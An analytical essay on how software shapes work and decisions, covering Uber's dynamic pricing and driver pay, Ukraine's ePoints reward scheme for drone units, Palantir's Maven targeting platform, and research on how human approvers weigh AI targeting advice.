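Under the "dynamic pricing" that Uber brought to Britain in 2023, software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app doesn't show the driver what the passenger will pay. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists the known inputs as the two locations, the time and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel. Uber does not disclose the others.

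Tariq accepts. His phone records the route and times, and afterwards the passenger gives him one star. This takes his average below the company's cut-off, as happened to Nadia, the courier, and the next morning he cannot log in.

The driver could have refused the £9 trip. Suppose it takes 25 minutes, and trips of that length normally pay £12. If he usually waits five minutes for a trip, he makes £24 an hour. The £9 trip pays only £21.60 an hour, so he should wait for a better one. If he usually waits 15 minutes, he makes £18 an hour, and the £9 trip is worth taking. The company can therefore lower the pay he will accept, without giving him any instruction, by letting more drivers onto the app so that each waits longer. This costs the company little because it does not pay drivers for waiting.

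Uncertainty about how the software treats refusals has a similar effect. Drivers told Binns and colleagues they suspected that refusing jobs brought fewer offers, and one described deciding to accept jobs "whether it suits me or not". A driver who suspects such a penalty will accept worse jobs even if the software ignores refusals.

### What 1.5 million Uber trips show

Binns and colleagues got around the secrecy by using data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. With Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, they collected the records of 258 British Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The files included passengers' fares but no trip number to link them to drivers' payments, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time.

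Before dynamic pricing, a trip's price depended on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed 20% of the fare, later 25%. In the year after dynamic pricing began, drivers' average pay per hour logged in fell from £22.20 to £19.06, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. Pay per hour spent driving to or carrying passengers fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

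Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to take a larger percentage of expensive fares, so its share of total fares can grow while its average cut stays the same. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. The researchers found that the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip.

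Uber said it did "not recognise the figures", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from the same period a year earlier, and that they received a weekly breakdown of what they had earned and what Uber had taken. This doesn't refute the finding on hourly pay, since total earnings can rise when more people drive for longer.

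The study's volunteers are a small part of roughly 100,000 UK drivers, though, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may have had more trouble than most. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the period, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Their evidence on how Uber's cut varies between trips is stronger because it comes from the company's own records.

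In September 2026 a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange filed a collective action in Amsterdam, alleging that Uber breaches data protection law by using pay software that makes fully automated decisions about drivers. Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

### How drivers push back

American drivers have pooled their records too. *FairFare* (Calacci and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects trip data for labour organisers, who recruited 45 drivers with 76,625 rides between them. Pooling the data let them calculate an average that no single driver could have worked out. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay, or 55%, plus $2.82 in tips. Binns and colleagues credit the project with influencing a Colorado law that makes companies show drivers the fare, distance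 and direction before they accept a ride.

Other drivers try to manipulate the software. In 2017 Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson, who study digital platforms, reported that Uber drivers in London and New York were using online forums to arrange to log off together. The software then registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares.

Such tactics work only while drivers understand the rules. Binns and colleagues tested how useful past experience was by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict the next year's pay. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived, less accurately than guessing the average. Trips from 2023 predicted pay in 2024 well again, so drivers could presumably relearn the system until Uber next changed it.

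### The EU Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, the law presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

In 2021 an Amsterdam court ruled that Uber's drivers were employees and called algorithmic management a "modern relationship of authority", according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. But in January 2026 an appeal court rejected employee status for the drivers as a group.

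The directive also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, so Tariq's automatic removal would be unlawful.

These rights depend on national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that only four did so in time. Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About half of the other member states were debating bills. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) noted in *Employees without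 Employers* that the upper house of Germany's parliament had recently still been asking the government for a draft.

### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, which began as a pilot in August 2024, awards military units points called ePoints. Suppose a crew flies an explosive drone into a Russian tank. The drone's camera cuts out on impact, so a second drone films the result from above. The unit uploads both videos to Delta, the military's battlefield information system, and analysts in Kyiv check them. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, based on a visit to those analysts, reports that a destroyed tank earns 40 points and a damaged one earns 20.

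The points then appear in the unit's account on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. The unit picks what it wants, the state pays, and the manufacturer delivers in ten days on average, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. The ministry says this equipment supplements central supplies. In 2025 a Vampire, a heavy drone that can carry a 15-kilogram warhead, cost 43 points, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*, so destroying one tank earned a unit almost enough points for a Vampire.

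People do much of the work, including filming, checking the evidence and setting point values. Software stores the evidence, tracks point balances and converts points into equipment orders. Mukhina (2026) reports in *What do front-line units pick most* that units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment by November 2026. Reconnaissance, evacuation and deliveries by ground robot also earn points.

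### Changing a point value

The full list of values is classified, but officials have announced many of the changes. A Russian infantryman was originally worth 2 points, then 6, and has been worth 12 since September 2025. In April 2026 the ministry made an enemy drone operator worth twice as much as an infantryman. On 4 December it announced that shooting down a jet-powered attack drone would earn five times as many points as shooting down an ordinary propeller-driven one (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

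Changing the points for a target can redirect a crew's effort without an order to stop hunting tanks. Suppose that one drone in ten destroys a tank and one in two hits a soldier (invented odds). A drone sent after tanks earns 4 points on average. One sent after infantry earns 1 point at the original value, 3 when a soldier is worth 6, and 6 when a soldier is worth 12. At 12 points, infantry become the better choice for a crew that wants more drones.

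Ukrainian officials claim large results for the scheme. Mykhailo Fedorov, who launched it as digital minister and later became defence minister, said that raising the value of an infantryman from 2 to 6 points doubled the number killed within a month. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government account, reports that drones eliminated more than 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. Officials told The Washington Post for *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 in April 2026.

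Points cannot account for all of this increase. Russia was sending more small groups of infantry forward, which gave crews more soldiers to aim at, and the programme had grown from a pilot to cover most drone units. A higher reward also gives crews more reason to film and submit their hits, so recorded casualties can rise faster than actual ones. The best evidence that points change where crews direct their effort may be soldiers' complaints that the change is for the worse.

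### Drivers and drone units compared

| | Ride-hailing driver | Ukrainian drone unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | Money for the driver | Equipment for the unit |
| **Knowledge of the price** | The driver sees the pay for one trip but not the formula | Units know what a target is worth before they attack |
| **Record** | The phone logs the trip | The crew films the strike and analysts check it |
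| **Poor results** | The driver may lose access to work | The unit earns fewer extra drones |
| **Orders** | The driver may refuse any job | Commanders can overrule the points |

The two cases differ most clearly over money. Uber gains when it pays a driver less for the same fare, whereas the ministry and its units want the same outcome, even though the units compete for drones. But a battalion commander said in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) that some operators also receive cash for destroyed enemy equipment, depending on their unit's command.

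Units also have some say over the values. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, reports that drone commanders argued about them at monthly meetings with the commander-in-chief, and that one meeting led to the increase for infantry. Uber's drivers had no comparable forum, and one told the Oxford researchers that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

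### When the measure distorts the goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The drivers who logged off together exploited this, because the software counted available drivers and could not detect that those who had logged off were waiting at the kerb.

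Ukraine's points system has had similar effects. When infantry were worth few points, Shevko writes, some drone teams chased armoured vehicles and ignored soldiers who were getting dangerously close. A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that units attacked vehicles that were already disabled and wasted time claiming each other's hits. Filming strikes as proof may also leave a drone unavailable to direct artillery.

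The videos are still a great improvement on the body counts of the Vietnam War, which American officers inflated under pressure to show progress. Video can expose a false claim, but it can't show whether the drone was needed more urgently elsewhere.

Some useful work never appears on video. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed mathematically that if an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, stronger rewards for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest. This fits Shevko's reports that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours and others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames a minority of selfish commanders rather than the points. He describes two commanders who each insisted that the other take credit for a vehicle. He may be right that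 most commanders are not selfish, but a scheme that rewards selfishness will probably produce more of it, and the ministry can change point values more easily than it can change how selfish commanders are.

The ministry does change the point values, though sometimes late. In June 2025 an officer complained that a skilled Russian drone operator was worth 3.2 points and an infantryman up to 12, although the operator was far more dangerous. The ministry corrected this ten months later.

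### The price of a life and the case for points

Dymytro also objected on moral grounds, calling the scheme the product of a "twisted mental habit of turning everything into profit". Killing enemy soldiers is generally lawful in war, and armies rewarded it with medals long before ePoints, but critics worry that a crew may come to see a person as part of the price of a drone. In *War Games*, Shuster raises the related concern that the game-like format may desensitise soldiers.

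The point values can encourage or discourage violations of the law of war, which forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Crews earn ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, which gives them a strong reason to accept a surrender. Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that inflicting a casualty earns 12 points. If that applies equally to wounding and killing, a crew gains no points by striking a wounded soldier again. But the BBC's analysts said that "hit" and "destroyed" earn different amounts. If that applies to people as well as vehicles, the scheme rewards a second strike. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because the list of point values is secret.

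Defenders of the points system say Ukraine does not have enough drones for everyone, so somebody has to decide who gets them. They also say crews know better than officials in Kyiv which models work in their part of the front. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, told The Washington Post. A soldier in a territorial defence brigade told the BBC that the points helped his unit replace what it lost.

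This is a strong argument for letting units choose their equipment, but a weaker one for allocating it by points, because past success partly reflects past supplies. Denys N., a drone pilot, compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club without resources never catches up. Petrov reports that the top two units earned 18% of all points in one month. They may well be the most skilled, but an efficient allocation depends on what additional drones would achieve, and ten more could make a bigger difference to a unit that has almost none.

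The ministry has partly accepted this. In June 2026 it began guaranteeing units a minimum monthly supply of drones because supplies still varied too much between brigades for them to plan, according to Glavnoe's *Федоров анонсував новий стандарт забезпечення Сил оборони дронами* (2026). A unit on a quiet stretch of the front can now expect some drones even in months when it has nothing to film.

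## How a military targeting platform organises the work of striking

Palantir's Maven Smart System organises the work that comes before a strike, whereas Ukraine's drone crews receive their points afterwards. Maven gathers intelligence, marks and lists possible targets, suggests a weapon for each and passes on the order to attack. It is a decision-support system because an officer still has to approve the strike, but most of what that officer knows about the target may come from Maven itself.

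The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It distinguishes the platform from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced it and also develops models for recognising objects in images. CSIS relies heavily on Palantir's documents, official demonstrations and Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, so its description is a better guide to what the platform can do than to how tired officers use it in practice.

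### From a camera feed to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher, half hidden under trees beside a village road. The video joins radar images, satellite pictures, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The software brings these sources into one interface, so an analyst can compare a radar image with the drone's video without changing systems. Officials and engineers decide which sources to connect. A user can easily search the connected sources but has little reason to think of one that is missing, such as the separate tool that held an analyst's note about the Minab school.

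Next, a computer-vision model finds the truck in the video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The military automates this step because it collects far more images than people can look at. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. The boxes make it quick to check what the model has found, but an analyst who looks only inside them will miss anything the model has overlooked.

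Even when targeting software correctly detects a vehicle, someone still has to find out who is in it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Project Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor called Barakat later said that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the attack hit civilians even though the software had correctly detected a vehicle.

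The launcher now appears on a map shared by users in different headquarters, along with friendly forces and information about civilians in the area. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. With a shared map, they don't have to argue over whose version is current. But if a symbol is wrong, everyone sees the same error at once, and two officers who agree about it may both have checked the same entry rather than confirmed it independently.

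If the launcher seems worth attacking, it joins a queue of proposed targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. People have to decide what counts as important. Once they have a ranked list, it is easier to take the next target from the top than to ask why it is there or whether another strike is needed.

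The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons for the job and ranks them. In official demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose artillery could strike the launcher in two minutes, an armed drone in four, and a jet with a heavy bomb in nine. Sorting by time puts the artillery first. An officer worried about the village might prefer the drone, because its missile is small and its crew can watch the road. If the screen does not rank the options by expected civilian harm, the officer has to remember to consider it.

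Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. The user can then send the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Using a single screen makes it easy to go ahead with a strike. An officer who doubts that the truck is a launcher can refuse, but to get a better look, the officer has to find a drone and wait for it while other targets stay in the queue.

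After the strike, users watch the result through the same feeds. According to Klare, the system can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A burnt-out launcher is easy to recognise from the air, but people inside a neighbouring house are not. If the damage report includes only the launcher, the system will count the strike as a complete success when it produces the new list.

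### What the language models do

Until late 2024, Maven's best-known models recognised objects in images. Palantir then arranged to bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto classified networks through Palantir's software layer, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, this layer includes Maven Threads, which analyses documents users upload, Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants that can draw on the organisation's own information, and Maven Logic, which lets people build functions on a language model without writing code. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

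Accounts of the models' part in targeting differ. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that the models can look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, says Maven's other algorithms identify potential targets and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Klare gives Claude a larger role and says the combined system can generate and rank target lists. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites press reports that Maven and Claude together suggested coordinates and ranked targets in Iran, but adds that this does not establish that AI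 independently chose every target.

The narrower description seems better supported, because it matches the documented tools and does not require knowing what happened inside a secret operation. Still, sorting targets is hard to separate from choosing them. If a planner asks the model which twenty of 300 missile sites matter most and attacks those twenty, the model's answer has largely determined the targets. None of these accounts records how often planners changed such an answer.

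By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved Maven off Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official who said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Two language models can rank the same sites differently, so tests of the platform with Claude do not show how it performs with either replacement.

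### From drone footage to 100,000 users

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage, which its analysts could not keep up with. According to Manson's book, the project was introduced in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

Much of the later development took place with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the corps's deputy commander in MeriTalk (2024), software searched images of a wide area for potential targets, and soldiers then passed them digitally to a unit that could fire. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven. The results were mixed, and snow, dense foliage and decoys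 caused problems.

In May 2024, a five-year contract extended the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it had more than 20,000 users. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, and said the department was extending the platform to all the combatant commands and the National Guard Bureau. In October, the Marine Corps opened the platform to every command and organisation in the service (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

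The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* says NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of NATO's own version of the platform on 25 March 2025. It is for use by Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The agency planned to have it in use within 30 days.

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the first strikes on Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has a place in the defence budget, which makes it much harder to drop than an experiment. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for directing fire. It wants Maven to help connect the sensors and weapons of all the services and allies. Congressional auditors said in 2025 that this goal still lacked a guiding framework.

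Maven is also spreading beyond targeting. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by September 2026 it covered logistics, supply chains, readiness and budget data, and was expanding into simulation and the placement of forces. Commanders may soon rely on Maven as much to run a supply depot as to run a targeting cell.

### How fast it is

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, is the source of the most quoted figure. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The result is impressive, but an exercise is easier than a war in some respects, since nobody dies if a target is wrong. The comparison also covers only output, so it does not show whether the smaller group made fewer mistakes.

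A second figure is 1,000 decisions an hour, which Probasco's study called the "ultimate goal" in 2024, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said the following year that Maven could already do this, counting decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people share 1,000 decisions equally, each person makes 50 an hour and has 72 seconds for each. If two people have to check every target, that falls to 36 seconds. This may be enough to dismiss a haystack that the software has flagged, but it is very little time to establish who lives in a house.

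In Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the platform. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to software, because the pace of strikes also depends on the number of aircraft and missiles available, and planners can prepare the first day's list long before a war. That preparation probably helps explain why the first day's total was about three times the 38-day average.

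An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models add a fivefold increase. Nobody can check this without knowing which tasks the official timed, or how.

### Somalia before and after Maven

There is less evidence on harm than on speed. In November 2026 Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, and The Intercept, an American news site, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Project Maven's models arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives their figures. The changes and the deaths per strike below are calculated from those figures.

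| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| **Civilian deaths (minimum)** | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| **Deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as many |
| **Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times as common, or more |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the growth in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The rise in the toll per strike is less certain because the first period had only 64 strikes. With so few, one or two unusually deadly attacks could change the average substantially, and the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 could easily be chance.

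The greater problem is that other things changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement that commanders be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general then leading US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI. They were also already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

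The study acknowledges these other causes. Its headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events but suggests a causal link that the figures cannot support. Its more modest conclusion is sound. It found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, although supporters say such systems do. Testing Maven's effect would require comparing strikes that used the software with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

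### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In at least one case, the military says it does not know either. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away.

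Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, and in January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Together, these statements seemed to be the first official admission that an AI-assisted strike had killed a civilian.

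When Airwars put this to Central Command for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then undermined that answer by saying the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars says the hundreds of military assessments of civilian harm it has read did not examine the technology used to select the target.

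Even a complete record might not show that the software was at fault. If the car was the intended target, computer vision may have identified it correctly, and the mistake may have been to fire while al-Rawi stood beside it. But without such a record, the military cannot learn whether its models contribute to deaths like his, and neither Maven's supporters nor its critics can cite the case with much confidence.

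### Precision, delay and the number of strikes

Supporters argue that better information leads to fewer mistakes. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It is reasonable to expect some improvement, because copying information by hand causes errors. Someone who types a latitude of 35.41 degrees instead of 35.14 moves a target about 30 kilometres. A platform that carries the coordinates from the map to the order removes that risk.

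Speed can make a strike more precise. The launcher in the earlier example may drive off in ten minutes, and a missile that arrives after that hits an empty road or whoever has stopped there since. This argument is much weaker for buildings, such as the school in Minab, because they will still be there tomorrow. Delaying the strike by a day for more checks usually has little downside, unless the attack depends on surprise.

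Critics worry that removing the delay also removes chances for people to catch a mistake. When people had to move a detection through eight or nine systems, several of them handled it, and any of them might have noticed a playground. Hudson argues that the Pentagon is making permanent a set of systems "built to compress the time for human deliberation". The old delays were an unreliable safeguard, though, and did not prevent the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the target again, and a military could deliberately build that check into a fast platform.

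Commanders can use the time that software saves to study each target for longer or to attack more targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, a team with 100 working hours and ten targets would spend three hours on analysis, or 18 minutes per target. If software did all the collecting, the team could spend ten hours on each target, or keep to 18 minutes and get through about 333 targets. Supporters of Maven tend to describe the first choice, while critics fear the second. The strike figures from Iran suggest that commanders used much of the saved time to attack more targets, but nobody has published how long analysts spent on each one.

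Officials also tend to praise the platform for the number of targets it helps strike. At a conference in September 2026, Stanley noted that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and said, "That's data-centric warfare." The White House divided its total into categories such as air defences and industry. These numbers measure what American forces hit, not what Iran could still do afterwards or whether the damage changed its government's decisions. Like Ukraine's points, praise for a high count could encourage attacks on targets that matter little.

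Supporters reasonably reply that speed can serve strategy directly. American officials say that rapid strikes kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. If, for illustration, Iranian crews could repair ten radars a day, a force that destroyed eight a day would fall behind, while one that destroyed twelve would gradually leave the defenders without radar. But this benefit is limited, because once the radars are gone, more strikes achieve nothing further against them.

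Producing targets faster also means using up weapons faster. At the same conference, Stanley asked whether the military had the supply chains to sustain that pace for months or years, and said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last. He said the department was "really good" at using data tactically, but not at connecting that data to procurement and logistics. He said he was now working on how to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

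## What a human approver adds

Suppose a targeting platform proposes a strike on a warehouse it lists as a weapons store. The record is two years old, and a food charity has since moved in. An officer has to approve or reject the proposal. Her review protects the people inside only if she can find out about the charity and then stop the strike.

### What a reviewer needs

Hale needs time to find and study a recent satellite picture. The 20 seconds that one Israeli officer said he spent on each name from Lavender would not be enough.

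The approver also needs information that the platform did not use. If every screen repeats the same old record, she is only checking the record against itself. The ICRC wants designers to let users compare an output with another source. A 2026 article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which the system filters out competing possibilities and shows the commander a single "best" target, so the commander cannot notice if a better one existed.

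Hale also needs the skill to recognise a food queue from above and must know what kinds of mistake the software tends to make. An excellent image analyst who has never seen an outdated record cause a bad proposal may not think to check the record's date.

The rules may let Hale refuse a strike, but her career prospects may discourage it. According to the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know*, commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who follow the software can argue that they used the most advanced tool available. Hale would take a much greater personal risk by rejecting a strike on a real weapons store than by approving one on a charity.

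Finally, the approver needs to learn which of her past decisions were wrong. If nobody tells her what the missile hit, she will treat the next old record the same way. Reviewers lacked this feedback after the Minab strike because months passed without a full damage assessment.

Even if Hale lacked all five of these things, the log would still show that an officer approved the strike. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

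### A thousand targets in a day

The first day of the Iran war involved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Assuming one person needs 30 minutes to review a target carefully, reviewing them all would take 500 hours of work, so about 21 people would have to be working at any time. With eight-hour shifts, that requires about 63 people, or twice as many if two people check each target separately.

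A large headquarters could probably find 63 reviewers, so a shortage of review time is partly a staffing decision. At 30 minutes per target, the one specialist left on Central Command's civilian-harm team could review 16 targets in an eight-hour shift.

Planners may have checked many of the first day's targets before the war, so each one may have received more than 86 seconds. If they had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000, the other 200 would take 100 hours. But an early check can go out of date. Spending five minutes comparing each of the 800 with a current picture would add about 67 hours. The total would be 167 hours, or seven people working round the clock for a day. That is a modest amount of work for a check that might have revealed the school in Minab.

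More time helps only if reviewers can tell mistaken targets from valid ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 are mistakes, and reviewers catch 60% of them but also reject 5% of the valid targets. They prevent 30 wrongful strikes, let 20 through and turn down about 48 valid targets. Judging whether a reviewer adds anything therefore requires both error rates. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

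### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn report a large early experiment on these errors in a military setting. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five examples. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst suggested an answer, and participants could change their own. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

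People who knew least about AI changed their answers after receiving advice from an AI 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The results are harder to apply to officers because participants averaged only 53% correct on the practice examples, where guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's, so some of this switching may have been reasonable.

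In the follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice examples right, and the civilians got 52%.

Across all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which its advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while civilians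 barely distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues probably overestimate how often both groups rejected correct advice. They report a rate of about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test used an AI adviser, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516, which suggests that it includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the adviser agreed. Keeping that answer would count as rejecting the advice, even though the cadet had no reason to switch.

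The finding on wrong advice is more convincing, although it does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. The experiment also could not measure what people miss when software gives no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this kind of error when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

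### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

Two newer military experiments found little sign of blind trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), which seems to describe the same research, says that more detailed information closed the gap between the groups, but warns against relying too much on a single study.

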